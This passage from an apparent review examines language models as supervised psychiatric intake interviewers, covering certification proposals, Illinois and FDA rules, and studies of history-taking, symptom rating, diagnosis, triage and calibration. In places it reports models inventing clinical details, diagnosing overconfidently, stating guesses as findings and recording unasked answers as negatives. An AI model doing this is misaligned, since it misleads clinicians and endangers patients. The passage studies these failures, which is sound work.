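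Still, clinicians have to ask about paranoia and suicide, and patients already answer a question about suicidal thoughts when they complete the PHQ-9 alone on a screen. The atypicality argument cannot rule out such questions without ruling out much of existing practice. It applies more strongly to follow-up questions that a language model writes itself, because clinicians cannot check all of them in advance for ways in which patients might misread them, as they can with a fixed questionnaire.

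A clinic could therefore fix the wording of questions about psychosis and suicide and let the model improvise elsewhere. But fixed questions could miss symptoms like those of the young man in Nordgaard and colleagues' case, who revealed them only under flexible questioning.

### Dynamic Contextual Certification

Since they believe that atypicality can be reduced but not removed, Garcia and colleagues propose to manage it through the way clinics introduce a model. They call their scheme Dynamic Contextual Certification. A certificate would cover a particular use in a particular context, including the patient population and the kind of supervision, and would not declare the model safe in general. The scheme has four phases:

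1. **Pilot.** Clinicians use the model in a low-risk setting under close supervision. The example is support with cognitive behavioural therapy for people with mild depression or anxiety. The clinic logs conversations and collects feedback from patients and clinicians, looking for places where atypical interpretations begin to interfere with treatment. The aim is to learn where the model's limits are as well as to show that it is safe.
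2. **Targeted expansion.** Clinicians try the model with a neighbouring group, for example moving from patients with chronic depression to patients who have both depression and anxiety. Trained overseers watch for signs that the model does not suit the new group. Success with mild anxiety would not justify using the model for acute panic disorder or psychosis without a separate test.
3. **Conditional general use.** Wider clinical use, or even direct sale to consumers, can begin, but only for the combinations of use and context that have passed. Investigators must be able to reconstruct failures afterwards, as they do with an aircraft's flight recorder.
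4. **Continuous monitoring.** A substantial update to the model, a new group of patients or a newly discovered risk triggers another evaluation. Regulators can withdraw a certificate, just as they can withdraw approval for one use of a drug after it reaches the market.

Garcia and colleagues argue that such caution is justified even if few users interpret things atypically. They point out that about 23% of Americans had some form of mental illness in 2022, and that even a small share of them would be many people. They also argue that precautions should reflect a harm's severity as well as its probability, and that a few serious failures could damage trust in medicine among people the model never harmed.

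The scheme gives no pass mark for moving from one phase to the next. Garcia and colleagues acknowledge that general use would need new institutions to run audits and collect feedback, and that researchers do not yet know how best to evaluate and amend a neural network after a failure.

The phases are also hard to apply at intake, because they sort patients largely by diagnosis and no one has made one yet. A clinic that limited its pilot to mild depression might well have admitted Ruth on her referral and only then learned about her sleepless nights. A clinic could instead begin with patients whom a clinician has already assessed. It would then know whom it had enrolled, and the model's interview could not delay their care. But those patients would already have told their story once, so they might be easier to interview than new ones.

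### Alignment plausibility

People who want to wait for better assurance need some idea of what they are waiting for. Williams, Zannone and Mateen (2026), in *Alignment Plausibility*, propose a standard based on the way society comes to trust human therapists. Therapists follow a professional code, train until they can apply it, and then work under continuing supervision. Williams and colleagues want developers to provide something comparable for each part:

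- **Specified values.** General principles such as helpfulness are too vague to produce good clinical behaviour. Clinicians and people with experience of mental illness should help to write a more specific set. It might tell a model to withhold reassurance that would help a patient keep avoiding something, or to challenge a distorted belief gently and not echo it.
- **Training.** The developer has to build those values into the model through the choice of training material and the behaviour it rewards. Williams and colleagues warn that developers often use one language model to judge another's answers. If the judge has absorbed the wrong values, a well-written code may have little effect.
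- **Oversight.** After release, someone has to watch for changes in the system's behaviour and for harms that build up slowly, such as dependence on the chatbot. There must also be a way to report harm and act on the reports.

The term "alignment plausibility" comes from biological plausibility. Developers seeking approval for a medical product usually explain why it should work. The maker of a cuffless blood pressure monitor, for instance, might show how the light signal it reads tracks blood flow. Alignment plausibility would require a similar explanation of why an AI system should behave safely, along with evidence from before and after release that it does. The claim would apply to a complete product with a defined health use, population and set of controls, so a developer could not reuse a claim about a therapy app to support an intake interviewer.

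Williams and colleagues distinguish three ways to argue that an AI system is safe. A developer can show that the system is incapable of causing harm, that outside controls prevent it from causing harm, or that people can trust it not to cause harm even though it could. They think mental health chatbots need the third argument. A model that can discuss suicide may do so in harmful ways, and a filter that checks one message at a time will miss harm that develops over weeks.

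An intake interview usually lasts a single session, so harms that develop slowly matter less and outside controls can prevent more harm. The component that checks g-AMIE's messages and the physician who reviews its notes are both such controls. A clinic could reasonably ask for less proof of the model's own values if it had good evidence that they worked. The physicians' mixed record in editing g-AMIE's diagnoses is a reason to ask for that evidence.

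The proposal also lets developers choose their own measures, although regulators could set minimum expectations. Williams and colleagues admit that the science of measuring alignment is far less mature than the physiology behind biological plausibility. They see this as a reason to adopt the standard now, because it would push developers to create better measures. Until those measures exist, a regulator could struggle to tell whether a system is safe or its documentation is merely persuasive.

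### What Illinois forbids

The Illinois General Assembly restricted AI therapy without waiting for better measures. Its *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* took effect on 1 August 2025. The Act's stated purpose is to ensure that qualified professionals deliver therapy and to protect consumers from unqualified providers, including unregulated AI systems. National Law Review's *Illinois Bans AI Therapy, Preserves Human Oversight in Care* (2025) quotes another aim, protecting the jobs of the state's behavioural health workers.

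Despite its focus on therapy, the Act reaches assessment, because it defines therapy services to include services provided "to diagnose". A licensed professional may not let AI:

- make independent therapeutic decisions;
- interact directly with clients in any form of therapeutic communication;
- generate therapeutic recommendations or treatment plans without the professional's review and approval;
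- detect emotions or mental states.

Under Illinois law, therapeutic communication includes talking directly with clients to understand their thoughts, emotions or experiences, which describes much of an intake interview. A psychologist there who let a language model interview Ruth would probably break the law, even if he read every word afterwards. His review makes it lawful to use AI-generated recommendations, but not to let the AI lead the conversation.

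The permitted uses are mostly office work. AI may help with scheduling, reminders, billing and routine messages about logistics. It may also analyse anonymized data, find outside resources for a client, and prepare and maintain client records, including therapy notes. The professional remains fully responsible for the results. If the AI's work involves recording or transcribing a session, the client must receive written notice of the AI's purpose and specifically consent to its use. Accepting general terms of use does not count as consent. Each violation can bring a penalty of up to $10,000.

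The Act therefore requires the professional to conduct the interview and allows the model to write it up, which reverses the division of work that supporters of supervised intake propose.

It is less clear how the Illinois Act applies to psychiatrists. Its definition of a licensed professional includes psychologists, social workers, counsellors and psychiatric nurses but excludes physicians, so the four prohibitions on licensed professionals do not directly bind psychiatrists. However, the Act separately bars any individual or company from offering therapy services to the public, including through internet-based AI, unless a licensed professional conducts them. A psychiatric clinic would need legal advice before relying on the exclusion.

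Covington's *FDA to Convene Advisory Committee Meeting on GenAI Mental Health Devices* (2025) reported growing attention to the subject in several other states by September of that year. A clinic outside Illinois could not assume that the Illinois rules applied, because much depends on how a statute defines diagnosis and communication.

### The FDA and software for patients

Federal law raises a separate issue, which is whether the software is a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates devices and may require a developer to obtain its authorization before selling one. Congress has excluded some clinical decision support, meaning software that helps professionals make decisions about patients. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exclusion. To qualify, the software must meet four conditions:

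1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests and sensors.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional.
4. It allows the professional to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that he or she does not have to rely mainly on the software.

Software that supports or gives recommendations to patients or caregivers fails the third condition and is a device. A model that sent Ruth's psychiatrist a ranked list of possible diagnoses might qualify for the exclusion. If it also told Ruth that she might have bipolar disorder, that function would probably be a device.

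Even the psychiatrist's list would have to show what it was based on. The FDA recommends identifying the information used, describing how developers validated the software and pointing out missing data. Its guidance gives the example of software that ranks depression treatments using a database of clinical studies. The FDA considers this software a device because the professional cannot see the full studies or tell which best match the patient. A model that ranked Ruth's diagnoses without showing which answers it had relied on could be considered a device for the same reason.

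Urgent uses fail the fourth condition because the professional may not have time to check the software's reasoning. The FDA adds that automation bias increases when someone has to act quickly. Its examples of devices include software that detects a life-threatening condition, such as stroke or sepsis, and alerts a professional. An alarm for immediate suicide risk would probably also count as a device. A developer who added one to make an intake interviewer safer could bring that part of the product under device regulation.

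The FDA's guidance on clinical decision support software deals with recommendations, so it does not settle the status of an interviewer that only asks questions. It is also non-binding. The FDA issued it on 6 January 2026 and replaced it with a slightly corrected version on 29 January. Its commissioner presented the guidance as a way to cut unnecessary regulation, but Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that it keeps many existing policies and is not a fundamental deregulatory shift.

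The FDA had already asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee about generative AI for mental health. By the committee's meeting on 6 November 2025, the agency had authorized more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices, but none that used generative AI for a mental health condition, according to its *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025). An FDA official described diagnostic tools ranging from data-collection apps to systems that analyse conversation, so a developer would be unwise to assume that an AI interviewer falls outside the agency's remit.

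The committee considered a hypothetical chatbot that would treat adults with major depression on prescription. The FDA then asked about selling it over the counter and letting it diagnose people who had never seen a clinician. Craven (2025) reported in *FDA questions on genAI-enabled chatbots raise concerns from expert panel* that members seemed shocked by the questions and were at times lost for words.

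According to the FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025), committee members saw some benefits in the prescription device, including earlier access to therapy, especially in rural areas. But they wanted a professional to carry out a comprehensive evaluation first and check for medical causes such as substance use or metabolic conditions. They considered autonomous diagnosis far riskier because it requires ruling out other conditions, judging severity and detecting suicidal thoughts, which they agreed AI systems at the time could not do reliably. Before accepting it, they would want close agreement with clinicians' diagnoses, extensive randomized trials and a way to stop or escalate when the system was uncertain. For the prescription device, they favoured testing in steps that began with clinician oversight, much as Garcia and colleagues do.

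The committee objected most strongly to diagnosis without a clinician, so its strongest objections do not apply directly to supervised intake. But its main safeguard was the clinician's own evaluation, and an intake model would take over part of that evaluation. A psychiatrist who relied on a poor history could carry its errors into the evaluation meant to catch them.

### What happens to patients if clinics refuse

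Supporters of access reply that a refusal leaves patients waiting or sends them to chatbots that no clinician supervises. The FDA (2025) acknowledged in its questions to the committee that the country has too few mental health providers and that new devices might help. At the meeting, Nicholas Jacobson, whose Dartmouth team developed the therapy chatbot Therabot, urged the agency to consider how many people already use unregulated language models. Williams and colleagues cite surveys suggesting that about half of language model users with an ongoing mental health condition turn to the models for help.

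The Illinois law shows how a restriction can miss these users. It exempts publicly available self-help materials that do not claim to offer therapy, and a general chatbot might fit that description. If so, a resident could describe suicidal thoughts to a chatbot at home, but a psychologist could not offer that person a supervised interview with a language model.

Newton (2026), in *Psychologists warn of risks as AI use for mental health rises 49%*, reports how 197 psychologists, counsellors and psychotherapists polled by the British Psychological Society see this unsupervised use. They had seen a 49% rise over 12 months in the number of patients using AI for support, and seven in ten were somewhat or very concerned about it. Their specific concerns included the lack of clinical oversight (88%), inaccurate information (87%) and clients relying on AI too much (80%). About three quarters said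 it was harming clients' wellbeing.

The survey had only 197 respondents, too few to represent the profession as a whole, and practitioners who were already worried may have been more likely to reply. It recorded their impressions rather than measuring their clients' health. They were concerned about clients who seek support from AI on their own, so the survey did not evaluate intake interviews in a clinic. Their most common worry was a lack of clinical oversight, which supervised intake is meant to provide.

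Even so, offering an intake interview might not draw people away from general chatbots, because many use them for comfort or advice, which an interviewer that only collects a history doesn't provide. Ruth could finish her interview and open ChatGPT the same evening. If the clinic refuses to use a model, she loses the chance that someone will notice her risk or see her sooner.

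## Whether the assessment is accurate enough

Someone will notice Ruth's risk only if the interview brings it out. For an intake to be accurate, the model has to elicit the facts, such as Ruth's sleepless nights last spring, and rate the symptoms they indicate. It then has to rank the possible diagnoses and judge how soon a clinician should see her.

An error in an early task usually leads to errors in later ones, because a model cannot weigh a symptom it never asked about. Most studies test only some of the tasks. Some give the model a finished transcript, so it never has to choose what to ask. Others let it interview someone but score mainly the final diagnosis.

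### Eliciting the facts

The most detailed evidence on interviewing comes from a Google intake agent, which *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* presented in October 2026. The researchers began with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a lightweight Google model, and trained it by reinforcement learning. In this method a model attempts a task many times, and training makes its higher-scoring behaviour more likely. It worked as follows:

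1. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a larger model, wrote detailed patient cases. Automated checks removed contradictory and duplicate ones, which left 48,243 psychiatric cases.
2. Another model played the patient. It updated the patient's mood and openness after each message, so a patient might withhold something until the agent had earned some trust.
3. The agent interviewed the patient, then submitted a differential diagnosis, a level of urgency and a management plan.
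4. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the whole encounter.
5. The agent interviewed the same patient several times, and training reinforced the conversations that scored above the average for that patient.

The score was

R = 3C − A − B − E,

with a floor of −6 and a ceiling of 3. C measures clinical quality from 0 to 1. A is the largest penalty for errors such as inventing facts or recommending an unsafe treatment. B is the largest penalty for failures such as missing a warning sign or a critical question, and E covers technical errors and excessive length. An unsafe treatment costs 3 points, enough to cancel a perfect clinical score.

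The researchers then tested the agent with 32 psychiatrists, who played patients in 60 scenarios. In each scenario, one psychiatrist played the same patient twice, once with the trained agent and once with the base model (the same Gemini model before this training), without knowing which was which. Both models had the same detailed instructions. Fifteen other psychiatrists scored the transcripts and gave the trained agent the higher total in 76.7% of the 60 matched pairs. It improved most at taking the history, especially past medical history and physical symptoms. On a five-point scale of clinical skill, where 3 means satisfactory, the trained agent averaged 3.04 and the base model 2.32.

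These figures compare the agent with a base model, not with clinicians. The base model was also a weak comparison, since it ended the interview after a median of only eight turns, while the trained agent took 60. At half a minute for each question and answer, 60 turns would take half an hour, and many patients would type more slowly. With simulated patients, the agent had finished in a median of 16 turns, and its training penalized conversations of 30 turns or more. The psychiatrists may have revealed information more slowly than the simulated patients did, or the different chat software may have lengthened the interviews, but the study did not separate these effects.

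Even so, in a further test with 127 simulated patients, the agent missed at least one critical question in 60.6% of intakes, compared with 96.9% for the base model. Because a single omission from a patient's checklist counts as a failure, the agent may still have covered most topics. For example, an interviewer who covered each of ten topics 91% of the time, independently, would miss at least one in 61% of interviews. But the missed topic can be the one that matters. If the model asked Ruth about everything except her medicines, her history would look nearly complete but lack the steroid.

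*MentalHospital* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares language models with clinicians, using simulated patients built from 1,193 anonymized psychiatric records. It measures how much of the relevant information each interviewer recovered. Five psychiatrists and three psychology experts recovered 82% on average, and 14 trainees recovered 78%. The best model, GPT-5.5, recovered 69%, and the others recovered between 19% and 51%.

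GPT-5.5 recovered 85% of the information about the main complaint but only 56% of that about the patient's mental state. The simulated patients' replies included written descriptions of their behavior, so the lack of a camera cannot fully explain the gap.

In one *MentalHospital* case, a patient says he is always anxious and sometimes hears strange sounds. GPT-5.5 asked whether the sounds were like someone whispering in his ear or came from outside. Qwen3-14B, a much smaller model, said how frightening that must be and invited him to say more. GPT-5.5 went on to recover 90% of the information in the case, while Qwen3-14B recovered 7.5% but scored far higher for empathy. A patient's or clinician's impression that a model listens well is therefore poor evidence that it has gathered the information needed for an assessment.

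### Rating the symptoms

Once a patient has described an experience, the interviewer must decide which symptom, if any, it amounts to. *Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment* (Lenz, Naamanka and colleagues, 2026) tested this task separately. Psychiatrists interviewed a trained standardized patient who played three people, one each with depression, mania and schizophrenia. Ten models then rated 100 items from the AMDP system, a catalogue of psychiatric symptoms widely used in German-speaking countries. They marked each item "absent", "present" or "not assessable".

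The researchers compared the models with 108 clinicians, most of them early in their careers, from three German hospitals. The comparison was deliberately unequal because the clinicians watched video recordings, while the models read transcripts with no description of how the patient looked or moved. Three senior psychiatrists who train others in the AMDP system set the correct ratings. They spent about three hours on each video, rating it separately and then discussing it until they agreed.

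GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview did best, with an accuracy of 0.72 against the clinicians' average of 0.68. Both groups found schizophrenia hardest:

| Interview | GPT-5.1 | Clinicians' average |
|---|---|---|
| Depression | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Mania | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| Schizophrenia | 0.60 | 0.58 |

None of these differences was statistically significant after Lenz and colleagues corrected for making three comparisons. They also warn that choosing the best of ten models, in its best configuration, exaggerates how well models do.

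The clinicians' scores varied widely around their average, from 0.36 to 0.89. They did better as a group than individually. The answer that most clinicians chose was wrong on 69 of the 300 ratings, whereas GPT-5.1 was wrong on 84. GPT-5.1 rated symptoms about as well as a typical junior clinician but less well than a vote among many of them. The study included too few experienced psychiatrists to compare GPT-5.1 with them.

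The clinicians tended to infer too much from the interview, while GPT-5.1 tended to infer too little. Most of the clinicians' errors came from marking items as present or absent when the panel considered them impossible to assess from the interview. GPT-5.1's most common error was to mark an absent symptom as "not assessable". In a supervised intake, this is often the better mistake because the psychiatrist knows to ask again, although asking takes up some of the time the model was supposed to save.

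Because the errors differed, Lenz and colleagues tried using GPT-5.1 to settle disagreements between pairs of clinicians. In the depression interview, its choice was right 69% of the time, compared with 42% for picking one of the two clinicians at random. In the schizophrenia interview, it was right 52% of the time, compared with 59% for a board-certified clinician. This was a simulation run after the ratings were complete, so no clinician could dispute the model's choice or be misled by it.

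A standardized patient may describe symptoms more clearly than a real one. *Large Language Models for Distress Rating in Korean Psycho-Oncology Interviews* (Kim, Son and colleagues, 2026) used interviews with 101 real cancer patients in South Korea. Psychiatrists rated 39 items from 0 to 3 as they talked to each patient, and three older models later rated the same items from the transcript. Agreement ranged from 0.82 to 0.87 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Two of the models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, found significantly more symptoms per patient than the psychiatrists did.

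A psychiatrist then reviewed the cases in which a model and the original clinician disagreed about whether a symptom was clinically significant. Depending on the model, 29% to 39% of the disagreements arose from ambiguous speech. Among the clear errors, the most common cause was misapplying the severity thresholds, for instance by misjudging how often a symptom occurred or how much it interfered with daily life. A follow-up question could resolve many of the ambiguous cases, but these models could not ask one. The psychiatrists had also conducted the interviews and marked the passage relevant to each item, which is help that an intake model would lack. Most of the patients were women with breast cancer, so the results may not hold for a general psychiatric clinic.

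### Ranking the diagnoses

Mohammadi, Akrami Shamsabadi and colleagues (2026), in *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses*, tested interviewing and diagnosis both together and separately. Their system, PsyCIDRA, has two agents. The first interviews the patient and keeps a private notepad of the evidence so far, topics covered, unresolved issues, possible diagnoses and the next one to three questions. It can also consult the criteria in ICD-11, the World Health Organization's classification of diseases, and 60 short guides written by experts, such as one on using shorter questions with a guarded patient. The second agent reads only the finished transcript and writes a report for an expert that lists up to three ranked diagnoses, or none.

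Mohammadi and colleagues compared PsyCIDRA with the same language model given simpler instructions. Both could exchange up to 16 messages with each patient. On 81 simulated patients the developers had set aside for the final test, PsyCIDRA put the right diagnosis first in 60.5% of cases and the simpler version in 51.9%, a difference of seven patients. The test required the exact ICD-11 code, so confusing a single episode of depression with recurrent depression would count as an error.

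The closest the study comes to a human comparison is an earlier stage in which two psychology experts interviewed 30 other simulated patients built in the same way. With the same limit of 16 exchanges, their first diagnosis matched the intended code in 29 cases. Those patients may have been easier to diagnose, but the result suggests that skilled interviewers could often get enough information within that limit.

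Better interviewing accounted for most of PsyCIDRA's advantage over a simpler version when both used its main model, GPT-5.6 Terra. On 53 cases used during development, the simpler version put the right diagnosis first 73.6% of the time. Replacing only its diagnosing agent raised this to 75.5%, while replacing only its interviewer raised it to 83.0%. A cheaper model gained more from the new diagnosing agent than from the new interviewer. A clinic with a strong model may therefore gain more from improving the questions than from improving the diagnosing agent.

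PsyCIDRA's accuracy fell from 83.0% on the development cases to 60.5% on the final test cases. One likely reason is that the final cases were more varied. Only nine of the 53 development patients had something other than a mood, anxiety or obsessive-compulsive disorder, compared with 44 of the 81 in the final test.

Testing on fewer conditions also helps to explain some of the higher accuracy figures. Wu, Wan and colleagues (2025) report in *WiseMind* that their system put the right diagnosis first in 85.6% of cases, but they tested it only on depression, bipolar disorder and anxiety. They also generated the patient profiles from the same DSM decision paths that guide the system's questions, which makes a correct diagnosis more likely. In their 180 "real user" sessions, the users were six people with backgrounds in computing, not patients, who retold the invented profiles in their own words.

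In Yang and colleagues' test, which covered 76 disorders, GPT-5.5 scored 50% for ranking specific disorders, compared with 83% for the experts and 73% for the trainees. The measure gives partial credit when the right disorder appears lower on the list, so these scores aren't directly comparable with PsyCIDRA's. GPT-5.5 scored 70% when it only had to identify the broad category. That could be enough to direct a patient to the right service, but not to choose a treatment.

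Google's agent also ranked diagnoses better after training. The independent psychiatrists judged its differential appropriate in 68.3% of the 60 consultations, compared with 33.3% for the base model. They read text that looked like a clinical record and did not know which version had produced it. The agent's treatment plans were comprehensive and appropriate in only 46.7% of cases, but an intake interviewer does not need to propose treatment.

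Mohammadi and colleagues also tested abstention with 101 adult volunteers in Iran, of whom 49 talked to PsyCIDRA's interviewer and 52 to the simpler version. Two psychologists read each transcript, without seeing the model's report, and decided whether it supported any diagnosis. PsyCIDRA's decision matched theirs in 79.6% of its cases, and the simpler version's did in 65.4%. Some of this difference may come from the two groups containing different people.

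In a fairer comparison, both diagnosing agents received all 101 transcripts. The psychologists thought 58 of them did not support a diagnosis. PsyCIDRA's agent made no diagnosis in 39 of these 58 cases, and the simpler agent made none in 27. Both diagnosed too readily, and even the better one diagnosed 19 people whom the psychologists would not have. A clinic could receive a summary that attributed a disorder to someone whose distress was real but did not meet the criteria for one.

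The psychologists also rated PsyCIDRA's interviewer slightly lower than the simpler one for diagnostic questioning (3.53 against 3.68 out of 5), although they preferred PsyCIDRA's rapport and flow. In the simulated interviews, the two had scored about the same for diagnostic questioning. PsyCIDRA's better results with volunteers may therefore come more from caution in the final report than from better questions.

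### Judging urgency

A clinic needs to know how often a model assessing urgency misses people at risk and how often it flags people who are not. Sensitivity is the share of people at risk whom the model flags, and specificity is the share of people not at risk whom it leaves unflagged. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who are at risk, and it depends on how common the risk is as well as on the model.

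Suppose that 1,000 people complete an intake and 5% of them are at acute risk. The model has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90%:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At acute risk | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Not at acute risk | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

The model finds 45 of the 50 people at risk and misses five. It also raises 95 false alarms, so its positive predictive value is 45/140, or 32%. About two in three alarms are false even though the model is right about 90% of people. In general, if a share p of patients is at risk,

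positive predictive value = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)).

If only 1% of 1,000 patients were at risk, the same model would find nine of the ten and raise 99 false alarms, which gives a predictive value of 8%. A developer who tested the model on a group in which half the patients were suicidal would get a predictive value of 90% with the same error rates.

The clinic can also make the model more cautious. At a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 70%, it would miss only one of the 50 people at risk but raise 285 false alarms. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what happens to the people it flags. A ten-minute call to each of the 140 people flagged at the original setting would take about 23 hours of staff time, which a service might accept to find 45 people at risk. If each alarm sent an ambulance or the police to someone's home, the 95 false ones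 would do real harm.

The five missed patients also have to be weighed against the alternative, since without the model the clinic might not have known about any of the 50. But if staff assume an unflagged patient is safe, and pay less attention to her than they would have if her referral were still unopened, the model has left her worse off.

None of the intake model studies considered here reports all the figures needed to fill in such a table. Google's *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* comes closest. It describes 256 adversarial presentations, which the researchers designed to make the agent fail. Some simulated patients hid a crisis behind ordinary physical complaints, and others invented symptoms or pressed for an unsafe prescription. The trained agent under-triaged 12.9% of the presentations and missed warning signs of acute harm in 6.2%, compared with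 30.5% and 10.9% for the base model.

The agent under-triaged 33 of the 256 patients, or 12.9%. These patients were unusually difficult, so that figure does not estimate how often the agent would under-triage people in an ordinary clinic. The share of emergencies it missed may be higher than 12.9%, because only a patient in immediate danger can be under-triaged, and some of the scenarios seem to have tested other skills. If half of the 256 had been emergencies, the agent would have missed 26% of them.

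The safety test also did not count over-triage. An agent that sent every patient to an emergency department would have had a perfect under-triage rate. The training score deducted 1.5 points for rating a patient as less urgent than she was and 2 points for inventing a clinical detail, but a clinic might reverse those weights.

The missed emergencies are hard to catch afterwards. A filter can block a dangerous prescription because it appears in the text, but if the agent never asks about a plan for suicide, there is no text to block. The Google researchers therefore recommend safeguards during the interview as well as a clinician's review at the end. One such safeguard is a checklist that stops the agent from finishing until it has asked the mandatory safety questions.

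Models can misjudge severity even when given all the facts. *Large language models for psychosocial risk assessment* (Vowels, Vohra and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet, both from 2024 or earlier, on 180 short case descriptions written from people's accounts of their own past experiences. Both models identified the type of risk correctly every time, but their severity ratings agreed less often with people's own. For partner violence, GPT-4 agreed with 88% of people's ratings and Claude with 86%. For suicidality and self-harm, the figures were 80% and 78%.

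Each description covered one main type of risk and stated the important facts plainly. A real patient might mention drinking in one answer and a violent partner in another, and leave the interviewer to connect the two. Newer models may judge severity better, but they would still have to get this information from the patient first.

### What text cannot carry

Google's researchers scored their agent only on the parts of the mental state examination that writing can reveal:

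- how the person's thoughts connect, including whether they keep to the point;
- what the thoughts are about, such as suicide, paranoia or a delusion;
- orientation, memory and attention;
- insight into the illness and judgement about how to stay safe.

A typed interview misses observations that can decide a diagnosis. A person with schizophrenia may speak little and show little emotion, while a person with severe depression may move and think slowly. In a chat window, both might send short, flat replies after long pauses, and so might someone whose phone is hard to type on. Text also makes it difficult to recognize catatonia (a disturbance of movement and responsiveness), intoxication or withdrawal.

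In Lenz and colleagues' study, nine of the 100 symptoms, including blunted emotion, restlessness and odd mannerisms, depended on observation. GPT-5.1 marked these as "not assessable" in 17 of 27 cases. In the schizophrenia interview, it rated none of the nine correctly. Excluding them raised its accuracy on that interview only from 0.60 to 0.66, so most of its errors had some other cause. The clinicians also struggled with this interview, even though they could see and hear the patient.

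An interviewer could ask patients to describe their own movements or appearance, but people with psychosis or mania may not notice what a clinician would. Video might eventually help. Lenz and colleagues doubt that current models can interpret non-verbal behaviour well enough, so they gave theirs only transcripts.

The lack of observation can also distort comparisons with clinicians. *Patterns vs. Patients* (2025) reports that language models outscored mental health professionals at diagnosing personality disorders from patients' written accounts of themselves. The professionals also agreed poorly with one another. The paper suggests that the text-only format may have put them at a disadvantage, because they normally rely on seeing the person. To find out whether a model can do part of a clinician's job, a clinic should compare it with clinicians working in their usual way.

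### How far to trust the reference diagnosis

Every accuracy figure depends on the reference answers being right, and in a simulation, whoever writes the case decides the answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro supplied the diagnoses for Google's training cases, and no clinician checked them individually. Three psychiatrists did review each of the 127 evaluation cases, and they agreed closely that the cases met the standards. However, only one psychiatrist scored each of the 120 transcripts in the main test, so the study doesn't establish whether another would have given similar marks.

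Assessments of real patients are usually checked against clinicians' judgements, which also vary. In Lenz and colleagues' study, two clinicians who watched the same video gave the same rating only 65.4% of the time. But in Kim and colleagues' study, a second psychiatrist re-rated 30 of the interviews and agreed closely with the first (0.91). Trained specialists can be consistent when they rate defined symptoms on a fixed scale, but that does not mean they would agree on a diagnosis.

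An imperfect reference limits how accurate a model can appear. Take a simple yes-or-no judgement, and suppose that the model is right with probability a, the reference is right with probability r and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = ar + (1 − a)(1 − r).

If the model and the reference clinician are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, they agree in 82% of cases, so the model looks less accurate than it is. Even a perfect model would score only 90%. But their errors may not be independent. If they make exactly the same mistakes, they agree every time, and the model appears perfect even though it is wrong about one patient in ten.

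The reference standard for risk is weaker still. Vowels and colleagues used people's own ratings of how much danger they had been in, partly because structured judgements by professionals predict suicide only modestly well. Someone who survived a dangerous period may underestimate the danger in hindsight, or may know better than any clinician how serious it was. The clinic in the screening example would face the same problem if it tried to count the patients it had missed. Most people at acute risk do not die by suicide, and an alarm that leads to effective help can look like a false alarm afterwards.

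Shared errors are most likely when the experts see only the information the model collected. The psychologists in Mohammadi and colleagues' study read the transcripts but did not interview the 101 volunteers. If a model had not asked Ruth about earlier episodes, they would have read an account of exhaustion and lost interest, and might well have also diagnosed depression. The study would then have counted the model's diagnosis as correct. To detect the omission, a clinician who had not seen the transcript would have to interview Ruth.

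## Whether the output misleads the patient or the clinician

A report can mislead its reader even when its diagnosis is correct. Suppose a model never asks Ruth about earlier episodes. It infers bipolar disorder from her brother's diagnosis and writes that she has a history of mania. The diagnosis may be right, but her psychiatrist now believes that Ruth described a manic episode when she did not. A weaker model might suggest only depression and add that it had not asked about earlier episodes or medicines. Its list of diagnoses would be worse, but the psychiatrist would know to ask about both.

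An intake model can mislead people in four main ways:

- It states a guess as a finding.
- It records details that the patient never gave.
- It records "no" as the answer to a question it never asked.
- It leads the patient to take a provisional hypothesis for a diagnosis, or the model for a clinician.

### Guesses and calibration

A guess does less harm if the reader can see how uncertain it is. A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If it gives a diagnosis the probability p, then

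P(diagnosis is correct | stated probability = p) = p.

About 70% of the diagnoses it calls 70% likely should therefore be correct.

Take two invented models that each assess 100 patients:

| | Stated confidence | Patients | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Model B | 90% | 50 | 45 | 5 |
| Model B | 50% | 50 | 25 | 25 |

A less accurate model can lead to fewer wrong diagnoses after review if its confidence is calibrated. Suppose two models each assess the same 100 patients. Model A is right about 80 of them but is overconfident, so all its reports look equally reliable. Model B is right about only 70, but it is calibrated. A psychiatrist has time to reassess half the patients and corrects every error she finds. With Model B, she chooses the 50 uncertain cases, corrects 25 errors and leaves five. With Model A, she has to choose at random, so on average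 she corrects ten errors and leaves ten.

The model's confidence has to be calibrated, and it also has to rise and fall with the evidence. A model that called every diagnosis 70% likely, and was right 70% of the time, would be perfectly calibrated, but the psychiatrist still would not know whom to reassess. When there is too little evidence, the model should ask for more, or abstain if none is available.

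### Diagnosing too early and abstaining too often

Presacan, Grama and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Before You Diagnose*, tested whether models recognize that they have too little evidence. Their benchmark, Safe-Psych, uses 1,048 anonymized notes on adults admitted to a psychiatric hospital in Romania. The researchers used a language model to translate the notes into English and divided each into as many as five parts:

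1. the symptoms at admission;
2. the psychiatric history;
3. the psychiatrist's examination;
4. the psychologist's examination, usually with test scores;
5. other relevant diagnoses, such as stroke or epilepsy.

The model first receives one part of the case. If it outputs a request for specific information, it receives the next part, whatever the request was. If it outputs a diagnosis, the case ends. It can also abstain, which is premature if it has not yet received every part.

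Two psychiatrists independently read every complete note. They decided whether it supported a diagnosis and, if so, which part first made one possible. A third psychiatrist settled disagreements. The researchers did not use the hospital's diagnosis as the correct answer, because its clinicians had met the patient and might have known things the note left out. The two psychiatrists agreed in 90.4% of cases on whether a note was sufficient. When both thought it was, they chose the same part 94.1% of the time.

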